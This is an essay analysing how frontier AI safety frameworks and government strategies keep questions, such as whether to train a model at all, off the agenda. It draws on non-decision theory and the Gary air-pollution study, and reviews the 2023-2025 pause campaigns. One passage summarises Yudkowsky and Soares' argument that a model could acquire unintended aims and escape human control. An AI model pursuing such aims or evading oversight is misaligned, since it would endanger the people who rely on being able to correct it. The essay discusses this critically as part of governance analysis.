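# Which questions frontier AI safety frameworks and government AI strategies treat as settled

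## Safety frameworks, and the power to keep a question off the agenda

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023. Governments publish a looser counterpart, the national AI strategy, which states what they want from AI and how they plan to get it.

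A company's safety framework may describe in detail the tests a model must undergo before release, the executives who must sign the results, and the security of the computers that hold the model. The same framework may not mention who decided to train the model, why, or whether anyone had the power to decide otherwise. This omission may be harmless, just as an airline's maintenance manual doesn't need to discuss whether the airline should exist. But political scientists have argued since about 1960 that power also helps determine which questions come up for decision at all, and their concepts help distinguish a harmless omission from a question that somebody kept out.

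Five questions are worth asking about any AI safety framework or strategy: whether a company should train a given system at all, who decides, which harms count, how much risk is tolerable, and what follows if others go ahead regardless. A question counts as open if the document's writers name who decides it, what evidence to use, and a procedure that can return "no". It counts as settled if they answer it or assume an answer, and provide no procedure for reopening it. Settling a question can be reasonable. Most organisations have decided not to help terrorists, and would gain little from reviewing that decision every year.

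### How a company makes a frontier model

Work on a frontier model starts well before it is trained. The company estimates how capable a model of a given size would be, largely by training much smaller ones and extrapolating, and then commits money, chips and electricity to the large run. Deciding against the model would cost the least at this stage, but there is also the least evidence to base that decision on, because there is no model to test and the arguments on either side rest on forecasts.

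The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of data. Given the start of a passage, the model produces probabilities for what follows. The training software compares these with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. This repeats for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way so they can test a partly trained model, and they can stop the run.

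The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a math problem, and the software rewards success. Models can gain much of their practical skill during this stage, so a reassuring test result from the end of pretraining may understate what the finished model can do. The company can also stop at this stage, or test again before continuing.

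A company often uses a finished model in its own work first. This use, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The public cannot misuse the model at this stage, but a thief can still steal its weights, and the model can behave badly on the company's own systems. If the company later releases the model through a website or programming interface, it can withdraw it, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published.

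So a company can decide not to proceed at no fewer than five points: before the large run, during pretraining, during reinforcement learning, before internal use, and before release. A company that refuses only at the last point still has the model, has already paid for it, and has strong commercial reasons to find a way to release it. It therefore matters a great deal which of these points a framework's procedures apply to.

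### What a framework contains

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described the standard components of safety frameworks in an *Issue Brief* written some time after May 2024. The Forum calls this description a preliminary consensus among its members.

A company first names its risk domains. The Forum expects these to include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mentions increasingly autonomous systems as a possible addition and says there is no broad agreement yet about what else belongs. For each domain, the company then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Companies use these thresholds as a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure. The Forum wants companies to explain their reasons for each threshold and, where appropriate, to disclose what influence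 outside experts or the home government had on it.

The next part is a testing plan with a schedule. Tests might take place before deployment, before and during training, or each time capabilities grow by some multiple, such as two, four or six. The safeguards fall roughly into security measures, which stop people stealing the model, and deployment measures, which stop people misusing it. The last part, governance, covers who checks that the company follows its framework, how the company may change the text, and what role outsiders play.

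An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will have these safeguards in place". For example, a company might promise that if a model can give someone with ordinary laboratory training real help in making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until the company has filters that block such help and outside testers have failed to get round them.

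To apply the promise, the company recruits two groups of biology students and gives both the same planning exercise, a safe stand-in for the real thing. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the new model with its filters off. The group without the model gets 30 per cent of the steps right and the group with it gets 35. That gap is well below the threshold of 20 percentage points the company had set, so the model goes on sale. A year later, the group using the next model gets 60 per cent right, while the other group still gets 30. The gap is now 30 points, so the company has to hold the model back. It releases the model a month later, after the filters pass their test.

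The promise cost the company a month of sales, and without it the company might have released a model that gave amateurs serious help. But the company chose biology, the 20 points and the filters, and it ran the trial. It compared the model with the internet, and so measured marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. This let the company take a position on how much risk is tolerable without defending a figure for the total. The procedure also has only two outcomes, release now and release later. No result from those students could have led to the conclusion that the company should not have trained the second model, or should not start on a third.

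Real commitments can apply earlier than that, during development. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes a commitment to take "appropriate action" when a model passes a threshold before effective safeguards exist, such as restricting further development and public deployment until they do. It reports that every framework then in existence included such a commitment. The body of the brief applies the restriction to development *and* public deployment, but in the summary table the company commits to pause development *or* public deployment. Under the "or" wording, a company can meet the commitment by delaying release while it continues training. Neither version mentions internal deployment, and under the version in the body of the brief, the restriction ends once the safeguards are ready.

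On this outline, the question of whether to train a model is partly open. The procedure can lead to a delay or a refusal, but only because a safeguard is missing in a listed domain. It leaves out other objections, such as concern about the project's effect on employment or doubt that any private firm should make the choice.

### Who wins, and what never comes up

Whether such an omission involves power depends on what power is, which American political scientists disputed for much of the 1960s. The debate started from Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl, who taught at Yale, looked for power in New Haven's decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. As Steven Lukes describes the method in *Power* (1974), Dahl established who had proposed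 the winning option in each decision, who had vetoed someone else's option and whose proposals had failed. He counted these as successes and defeats, and ranked the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people ranked highest in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Scholars who worked in this way became known as pluralists.

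The method is useful because claims that a hidden elite runs everything are easy to make and hard to refute, and Dahl said what would confirm one. The supposed elite would have to regularly get its way on a set of important decisions where other groups wanted something else. His ally Nelson Polsby added that open conflict is the closest politics comes to an experiment. Someone who applied this method to an AI company would collect its disputes over launch dates and test results and see whether the safety staff or the product staff tended to win. That would be well worth knowing, but she would learn nothing about disputes that never took place. Dahl wrote that a political issue hardly exists until it has the attention of a good part of the politically active class, a definition that excludes neglected questions from the study.

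In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider wrote that all political organisation favours some kinds of conflict and suppresses others, because "organization is the mobilization of bias". By this he meant that rules, values and procedures favour some issues and keep others out. A committee with a fixed remit and a list of approved speakers makes some arguments easy to have and others nearly impossible, even when everyone present behaves well. The bias also affects who can take part. *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) quotes Schattschneider's guess that about 90 per cent of the population could not get into the system of organised pressure groups.

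Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz of Bryn Mawr College turned the remark into a criticism of Dahl in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). It became the most cited article in the *American Political Science Review* between 1945 and 2005, according to David Baldwin in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that power is visible in open decisions, but they argued that it has a second face, because people can also use it to limit decisions to safe subjects, so that nothing seriously against their interests comes to a vote.

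In a non-decision, a demand for change is stopped before it reaches the body that could decide it, which makes it hard to study because there is no vote to observe. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that an investigator can still identify the people with the grievance and the values and procedures that stood in their way. They also distinguished non-decisions from decisions to reject or postpone a change. If a company's board considers abandoning a training run and votes to carry on, or votes to postpone the matter, it has made a decision, and Dahl's method will detect it.

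Their example was a small town that the sociologists Vidich and Bensman had studied under the name Springdale. The school administrators there had real complaints, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. Nobody had ruled against them, and the town's leaders may not have known about the complaints. Jordan-Zachery, in the encyclopedia entry *Nondecision-Making*, calls this general pattern anticipated reactions, in which the weaker party makes no demand because it expects trouble if it does. An engineer who doubts that the next model should exist might be in the same position at a meeting called to choose its safeguards. Showing that she was would require her own account or some other trace of her doubt, since the agenda alone would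 not reveal it.

In their book *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz somewhat revised their position. In passages that Lukes quotes, they defined a non-decision as a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting" of a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. This makes non-decisions easier to look for, since people who make decisions tend to leave traces. Bachrach and Baratz did not require anyone to intend for a challenge to be suppressed or thwarted. Supporting the established process tends to protect those who benefit from it, who may not know they have challengers.

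The book also describes how people stifle a demand. The bluntest means is force, such as beating or jailing those who raise it. People can also use threats and inducements, such as threatening a critic's job or offering her a better one. Defenders of the existing order can appeal to an existing norm or procedure, for example by calling the demand unpatriotic or sending it to a committee for prolonged study. They can also change the rules, adding requirements that a demand must meet before anyone has to hear it. Appeals to procedure and changes to the rules matter most for published policies, because these policies consist of rules and procedures. A company that lists the kinds of evidence it will consider makes it harder to introduce any other kind, whether or not it means to.

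In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), a later reply to their critics, Bachrach and Baratz went further, writing that power in a reasonably stable polity belongs mainly to those who shape the norms, precedents and procedures underlying politics, rather than to those who make the decisions or even those who set the agenda. If they were right, an industry outline of what every framework should contain deserves at least as much attention as any one company's framework, because a firm writing its first framework may well start from the outline. That would make the outline influential, but it would not show that anyone had used it to stifle a demand.

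This last point follows from Bachrach and Baratz's own rules. In a passage of *Power and Poverty* that Lukes quotes, they held that an investigator who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume consensus, in which case there is no non-decision to discover. They thought that telling real consensus from enforced consensus was perhaps a job for a philosopher. They also conceded that a mobilization of bias can favour a clear majority, and gave opponents of the Vietnam War as an example of people who had discovered this. Jordan-Zachery notes that issues drop off agendas because they threaten somebody, and also because agendas have limited room. From outside, the two look the same. A safety team with three months and forty tests to run may leave out the largest question because it has no time for it, or because the question belongs to the board or to parliament. Critics of non-decision theory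 pressed this kind of objection hard, and Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities is the best-known attempt to answer it.

Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's account of power was still too narrow, because it looked for decisions and required both an observable conflict and a grievance. He argued that the bias of a system often persists through habit and institutional practice that no individual chose, that power is most effective when it prevents conflict from arising, and that people may have no grievance because somebody has shaped what they want or can imagine. His third view of power therefore includes latent conflict, a clash between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of the people they exclude, which the excluded may not recognise.

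This idea has an obvious appeal in AI. Suppose that nearly everyone at a company believes that somebody will build more powerful systems whatever the company does. The belief may be correct, but it is also very convenient for the company, and an employee who holds it will never ask for a vote on whether to go on. However, an analyst who may assign people their "real" interests can dismiss any evidence that they disagree with her, as Polsby had complained of earlier theories of class interest. Lukes answered that real interests are an empirical matter, and that the people concerned identify them by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, free of the power in question. One could try something similar here by comparing the views of staff with those of equally well-informed people who have no ties to the company. Even then, a difference might come from who chooses to work there rather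 than from the company's power over them.

In the 2005 edition, as Baldwin recounts, Lukes conceded that power over people can serve their interests, as with seat-belt laws or teaching, and that a person can have conflicting interests. Excluding a question from the agenda therefore does not necessarily harm people. The same person may, for example, want both protection from a dangerous model and the medicines it might help to find.

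Baldwin's larger complaint is that the three-faces account is unfair to Dahl. He points out that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six working measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, and that Dahl's 1957 definition was broad enough to cover control of agendas and beliefs. Dahl had once shown how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. He also recognized the second face. In a passage that Cobb and Elder quote, he supposed that the magazine publisher Henry Luce had a thousand or ten thousand times more control than he did over the alternatives debated at a national election. Baldwin seems right about the history, but the labels are still useful for distinguishing claims that need different kinds of evidence. The second face is the most practical for reading published documents, because it requires an identifiable demand and a describable barrier but no evidence of what people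 think.

### Two agendas and three streams

Cobb and Elder distinguished two kinds of agenda. The systemic agenda is the range of controversies that a society treats as legitimate public concerns. An institutional agenda is the list of concrete items before a particular body, such as a court's docket or a legislature's calendar. They argued that institutional agendas always lag behind the systemic agenda, that the lag grows during wars, depressions and technological change, and that conflict becomes more frequent and intense as it grows. They explained the lag without assuming that anyone conspires to cause it. Old business keeps coming back and crowds out new business, the officials who control the agenda bargain over it, some groups have better access than others, and custom excludes certain subjects, as it did for decades with federal aid to education in the United States. A group that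 fails with one institution may do better with another. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People got no support from Congress or the presidency at first and then made its gains in the courts. In these terms, a halt to training could be on the systemic agenda and still be on no company's institutional agenda. The concept fits companies imperfectly, because a company is not a polity and has no general duty to hear petitions, which is a reason to ask which public body, if any, has a halt on its agenda.

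In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked the reverse question of why an idea that has made no progress for years suddenly gets a hearing. From interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, he concluded that three streams run more or less independently. In the problem stream, a disaster or a worsening statistic leads people to see a condition as a problem that government should address. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, and the ones that look feasible and affordable survive. The political stream consists of elections, shifts in the national mood and the campaigns of organised groups. When the three join, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and advocates with a proposal ready try to get it adopted.

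Kingdon's account suggests that a question might also be missing from a framework or a strategy because nobody had offered a workable proposal, not because somebody stifled it. When officials and executives went looking for something to adopt, perhaps the people worried about dangerous models had a draft on thresholds and safeguards ready, while the people who wanted a decision on training itself had a warning but no procedure. If somebody stifled the question, there should be traces of a demand and of whatever stopped it. If it lacked a workable proposal, it should begin to appear in official documents after someone writes one and the political mood allows it.

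## Air pollution in two steel towns: how a non-decision can be shown

Matthew Crenson looked for traces of this kind in the politics of air pollution. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), part of which began as a University of Chicago dissertation on non-issues in city politics, he tried to explain why many American cities had lived with filthy air for years without making it a political issue. Lukes retold the study at length in *Power* as his main example of how to show power at work when nothing visibly happens.

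Crenson found that neither the level of pollution nor the social make-up of the population, such as how educated residents were, fully explained which cities acted. He then looked closely at two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago took action against its smoke in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

Crenson thought two differences between the towns mattered. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had U.S. Steel, which had built the town and was responsible for its prosperity. Gary also had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance.

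In Crenson's account, U.S. Steel's influence went through three stages. For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution, because people expected the company to object and win. Then activists raised it but made no progress for some years. Eventually the issue took hold, largely because the state or federal government was threatening to step in. Even then, the company's presumed wishes affected the contents of the ordinance.

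U.S. Steel seldom intervened directly in Gary's deliberations, and Crenson concluded that its "mere reputation for power" had been enough to hold the issue back. One of the town's campaigners remembered executives who would listen kindly, agree that the smoke was dreadful, and then do nothing for or against an ordinance. "If only there had been a fight," he said, "then something might have been accomplished!" A researcher using Dahl's method would have found hardly any disputes for the company to win.

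Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to see whether the pattern held more widely. Air pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept quiet about it. Strong party organisations generally held it back too. Crenson argued that this was because American party machines looked for specific benefits to trade, and a ward boss cannot give clean air to one supporter and withhold it from another.

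Places where industry had a high reputation for power were an exception. There, a strong party improved the issue's chances, and Crenson thought this was because the party could use the issue to bargain for industry's influence. Gary had both a powerful company and a strong party. If the same pattern held there, the party would have helped the issue, which makes the company the likelier cause of the delay.

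Two of Crenson's other findings apply well beyond air pollution. The first is that the costs of pollution control fall on a few firms, which oppose it strongly, while the benefits are spread so thinly that few people campaign for it. The second is that political issues affect one another. In cities where business and industrial development was a local concern, leaders tended to ignore dirty air. This counted against the pluralists, who expected issues to rise and fall independently. It also means that a question can drop off an agenda without anyone opposing it, if a more attractive question displaces it.

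A weakness of the 51-city comparison is that it relies on what local leaders thought of industry. If nobody in a town complains about the mills, its leaders may take that as a sign that the mills are powerful, so the lack of complaints would at least partly explain the mills' reputation for power. The comparison of Gary with East Chicago is less exposed to this problem because Crenson could follow events there over time, but it covers only two towns.

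### The case against studying things that did not happen

Nelson Polsby stated the main objection in 1963, before Crenson's book appeared. In a passage that Lukes quotes, he pointed out that for every event there is an infinity of alternatives that did not occur, and asked which of them a researcher should study. He would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in the community had wanted and failed to get, though he thought the method Dahl used in New Haven had a reasonable chance of finding these anyway if people had pursued them openly. He would not accept outcomes chosen because an outside observer thought they were important. If researchers choose outcomes that way, they will find that the town has suppressed whichever issue they care about, whether smoke or public transport.

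Wolfinger (1971) wrote in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that nobody, including the people who introduced the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on non-decisions. (Crenson's book came out the same year.) Wolfinger blamed the concept itself, which he thought made unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that researchers could rarely get. He also thought that even the data they could get would not support sensible conclusions about who had power.

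His best evidence came from Bachrach and Baratz's own work. Under their 1970 definition, he complained, a decision-maker seems to commit a non-decision every time he wins. In their study of Baltimore, they had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as non-decisions. They had even counted a business association's warm support for racial integration, because they thought it helped divide middle-class Black residents from militant ones. If appointing conservatives and appointing liberals both count as suppression, almost any appointment could seem to count.

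Wolfinger also showed that anticipated reactions can work against the people who are supposed to be in charge. In Springdale, where the school administrators had kept their complaints to themselves, the village board gave way to a Community Club once the club had gathered enough support for a measure, because board members feared a rival slate at the next election. In Seattle, the sociologist Delbert Miller had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of the leading figures he named favoured a right-to-work law but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure lost. Powerful people may therefore keep quiet too, so a researcher can't tell from silence alone who is dominating whom.

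Wolfinger's hardest argument, which Lukes reports, concerns people who don't make the demands that a researcher's theory predicts they would make if others left them alone. Wolfinger saw no way to tell whether power had stopped them or the theory was wrong.

People in Gary may not have wanted to breathe poison, as the theory would hold, but they also wanted to keep their jobs. A steelworker who hated the smoke could reasonably fear that an expensive ordinance would lead to layoffs, and because Gary depended on one company, she had more to lose than a steelworker in East Chicago. Crenson took the difference between one company and several as evidence of power, but it would also explain why sensible people in Gary were more cautious. His finding about industrial development fits this reading too. People in Gary also did not all stand to gain or lose the same amount. *Environmental Inequalities*,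 Hurley's later history of pollution in the city, emphasised how badly its poor and Black residents fared.

Another objection is that a group may fail to get what it wants even when nobody is stopping it. The political scientist Keith Dowding uses the term "blame fallacy" for the inference that if some people are powerless, other, powerful people must be stopping them. Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argued in *Rational choice and community power structures* that pluralists and their radical critics had both misread power by ignoring collective action problems. Clean air is a standard example. Each resident breathes it whether or not she campaigned for it, so each has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. A company that benefits from their inaction is what Dowding calls "systematically lucky", because its position in society gets it what it wants without it having to act.

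### A counterfactual and a mechanism

Lukes first replied that Polsby and Wolfinger were wrong to infer that a company had not exercised power from the difficulty of showing that it had. It may have done so even if nobody can show it. He then argued that every claim about power, Dahl's included, depends on a counterfactual, a statement about what someone would have done otherwise. In an open conflict, the loser has already said what she would have done. Without open conflict, the researcher needs other grounds for the counterfactual and must also identify the mechanism that prevented it from coming true.

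He thought Crenson had supplied both for Gary. Almost everyone agrees that being poisoned is bad, and it is more than plausible that informed residents would have chosen to avoid it. Crenson had also shown that similar people elsewhere made that choice when no single company dominated the town. The mechanism was U.S. Steel's reputation combined with its silence.

But Lukes attached the condition that cleaner air must not have meant unemployment. If the mills in Gary would have cut jobs, the counterfactual is much weaker. The company can be criticized for refusing to take a clear stand, because it was best placed to know what controls would cost and how it would respond to them. People who preferred their jobs to clean air had to guess how many jobs would be lost. The evidence supports Crenson's claim that the company's position delayed the issue, but it does not establish what Gary's residents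 would have chosen if they had known how many jobs were at stake.

The comparison with East Chicago also helps answer Dowding's objection. Residents of both towns had the same reason to leave the campaigning to others, yet East Chicago acted thirteen years earlier, so the collective action problem cannot explain the gap by itself. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) added that powerful people often make such problems worse, sometimes without meaning to. In the United States, for example, workers find it harder to form a union because the law does little to protect them from being fired. Lukes and Haglund agreed that people may fail to act together for many reasons, but thought researchers should still ask how much the power of those who usually win contributes.

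Frederick Frey, who had refereed Wolfinger's article, published a comment on it that defended a more modest version of the idea. Wolfinger's *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* listed the points on which the two men agreed: the research procedures that Bachrach and Baratz had proposed were unsatisfactory, researchers could usefully study policy one issue at a time, and nobody should use non-decisions to attack Dahl or the pluralists. Wolfinger also credited Frey with rescuing the idea from the ideological setting in which its advocates usually discussed it. In a footnote to his original article, Wolfinger had mentioned Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparing places might reveal what had failed to happen in one of them, which is close to what Crenson did.

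A researcher without a second town can compare the same place at different times. Lukes, borrowing from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, suggested watching what people do when the usual controls loosen, as happened in Czechoslovakia in 1968. He also pointed to Indian Untouchables who converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism when these religions offered an escape from caste. If people leave a system as soon as they can, their earlier acceptance of it was probably not wholehearted. Lukes conceded that such evidence is always indirect and inconclusive.

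John Gaventa, who was Lukes's student, used historical evidence. In *Power and Powerlessness*, first published in 1980, he studied the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. He wanted to know why people there seemed so quiet despite glaring inequality, and when they rebelled. He first examined how the valley came to be dominated by company power and how a wave of protest between 1929 and 1933 rose and was put down. He then turned to local elections and the miners' union in his own time. This history matters for Wolfinger's dilemma because when people have protested before and lost, a researcher has better grounds for thinking that their later silence is not contentment.

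Gaventa concluded that elites had won the decisions about resources, gradually used their position to keep important issues off the agenda, and over time instilled a sense of powerlessness. The anthropologist James Scott objected that the book underplayed resistance. Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, acknowledged the criticism and wrote that when he revisited the valley he found dozens of examples of organising, some new and some he had missed the first time. So a researcher who finds no resistance may have looked in the wrong places. This is a serious risk when studying AI companies, because employees can object in internal channels that outsiders never see.

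### A test for reading a document

This argument yields five conditions that should hold before anyone calls a question missing from a safety framework or a national strategy a non-decision.

1. Somebody is really making the choice. This condition removes most of Polsby's infinity. Gary's mills put smoke into the air every day, so the town was choosing to allow it whether or not it held a vote. A company that has the chips and money for a large training run is likewise choosing whether to start it. A government with no frontier developer on its territory may have no such choice.

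2. Someone has asked for a discussion of it. The demand may come from staff, legislators, scientists or the public, but it has to exist outside the analyst's head and the people who wrote the document must have been able to know about it. This is stricter than Lukes would like. It would miss the early years in Gary, when nobody dared to ask, and an analyst who wants to claim a case like that needs an East Chicago to compare it with.

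3. The document depends on an answer. A schedule of tests for next year's model makes sense only if there will be a model next year. A guide to reporting software bugs makes sense either way.

4. The analyst can name what keeps the question out. It might be a committee's remit, a rule about admissible evidence, or a reputation like U.S. Steel's. She should also be able to say who could have acted differently. Lukes's example is a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without knowing it. The company is still exercising power if it could have found out, whereas cigarette makers were not exercising this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

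5. The analyst has checked the rival explanations. The question may belong to another body, such as the board or a regulator. The people concerned may really agree. Or the organisation may have given a reasoned answer in some other document. It is also worth checking whether the people who raised the question ever proposed a workable way to decide it.

Published documents alone will rarely show whether the fourth and fifth conditions are met. When they don't, an analyst can say only that the document takes an answer for granted, which may still be worth knowing.

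### Five questions and four classes

An objection can fail on any of the five questions about training, deciders, harms, risk and rivals. Suppose an engineer thinks her company should not train its next model. She needs a stage at which the process can still be stopped, and a person or body with the authority to stop it. The harm she fears has to be one the company counts, and the risk has to be higher than the company will tolerate. She also needs an answer for colleagues who say a competitor will train the same model anyway. If the company's framework settles any of these questions against her, she may lose the argument without anyone discussing the others.

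Each question falls into one of four classes for a given document. It is *open* if the document sets out a way of deciding it that could produce the answer "no". It is *answered with reasons* if the document gives an answer and an argument for it, but no procedure for reopening it. It is *assumed* if the document states an answer without an argument, or makes sense only if a particular answer is true. It is *absent* if the document neither addresses the question nor depends on any answer to it. Questions that are assumed or answered with reasons both count as settled, but readers can dispute the reasons when a document gives them.

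Here is an invented clause from a company's safety framework:

> The Safety Committee will test each new frontier model before release for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Every January it will hear evidence from outside experts on this list of harms and may add or remove harms. The chief executive will delay a release until the model adds very little to the risk from tools already available, because withholding what people can get elsewhere protects nobody.

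| Question | Class | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Should this system be trained at all? | Assumed | The tests begin with a finished model |
| Who decides? | Assumed | The chief executive decides on release, and the clause gives no reason for this |
| Which harms count? | Open | A named committee hears evidence every year and can reject the current list |
| How much risk is tolerable? | Answered with reasons | The limit is a small marginal risk, with an argument for it |
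| What follows if others go ahead? | Assumed | The limit moves with whatever tools others release |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the clause never mentions competitors. If a competitor releases a model that helps amateurs make weapons, that model becomes one of the "tools already available", and the company may then release one nearly as dangerous. The clause therefore answers the question by allowing the company to follow. If it had set a fixed ceiling on risk instead, the question would have been absent.

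The class of a question depends only on the text, so it can't show that anyone suppressed anything. To claim that the company had made a non-decision about training, an analyst would need further evidence, such as a planned training run and a letter from staff asking the committee to consider whether it should go ahead. If the committee's chair had replied that its remit covered only finished models, that reply would be the mechanism of the non-decision. The analyst would then have to find out whether the letter went anywhere else. If the board considered the letter and voted for the run after hearing the staff's case, the committee's narrow remit was an ordinary division of labour.

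## Public calls to halt training, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technologies. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked for a pause that was public and verifiable and included every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

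The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. It said that only a handful of companies could train anything larger than GPT-4, and that they would use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" took positions on most of the five questions. It said that decisions about building such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilization, a wider range of harms than the weapons and cyberattacks that companies later put in their frameworks. OpenAI had already said that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems. The letter quoted that statement and said the point had come.

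Kahn (2023), reporting for *Fortune* as the letter came out, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image generators. The count later reached 31,810. Some of the early names were fake, which the institute blamed on a leak before publication. The institute's staff had drafted the text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month the letter was published.

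### Other demands

A pause is only one way to halt training, and an objection to a pause may not apply to the alternatives. One alternative is to block a single system. In the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington group, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds, then let it return about a month later after OpenAI made changes. An official body could evidently block a particular system quickly if the objection fell under a law it already enforced. But both cases concerned the release of models that already existed.

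Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for over two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers build a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and that this can leave it with aims that only loosely resemble what they wanted. In their view, a system far more capable than people would pursue those aims using resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. Everyone would die, so engineers could not learn from the failure as they usually do.

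Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain of disaster than their argument allows. Developers train a long series of models and can study strange aims in the weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on a system too weak to escape may fail on one that can. That could be true, and it is a reason to fear disaster, but it doesn't justify being nearly sure of it. They want an international treaty to monitor all large collections of AI chips, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and they want governments to be willing to enforce it with military strikes. The halt they call for would have no end date.

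The Future of Life Institute published a shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute's web pages have shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures, presumably on different dates.

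The supporters were more politically varied than those of 2023. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Supporters described the demand differently. Russell said it was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts wanted to ban superintelligence.

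Russell's description fits the text better. The signatories call for a conditional prohibition, which resembles an if-then commitment except that the burden of proof must be met before development. But they don't name anyone to certify that scientists agree or that the public has bought in, so they leave the question of who decides almost as unsettled as many companies do.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, announcing a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules.

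### How companies and governments replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told a Senate subcommittee that it had no plans to start in the next six months. OpenAI was therefore holding off on its next flagship model for about as long as the letter asked, but it had made that decision itself and could reverse it without telling anyone. Also in May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

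The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said at the hearing that the rest of the world would not pause and that he preferred safeguards. A group of parliamentarians working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns but found parts of it alarmist. They called for an international summit.

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to cooperate on research and testing, but their declaration did not mention halting training. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved to investment, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

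Most of this does not fit the means of stifling a demand that Bachrach and Baratz described. Altman and Blumenthal openly rejected the demand and argued against it. There is no sign that anyone used force. OpenAI did use a more general threat. Until May 2024, it told departing staff in their exit paperwork that they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. This could have kept people quiet about training decisions, among other things, but nobody has shown that it was aimed at calls for a halt, and OpenAI dropped it after the press reported it.

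Vance's speech is closer to an appeal to an existing value, because a delegate who wanted to discuss stopping would have had to speak against opportunity. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley is the closest match to sending a demand away for study. Bengio, who had helped with the 2023 letter, agreed to chair the report, which was meant to summarise evidence without recommending policies. Scientific panels, including those on climate, often work under such a rule for good reasons. But it meant that the most prominent official group studying dangers from frontier AI could not recommend a halt, whatever it found.

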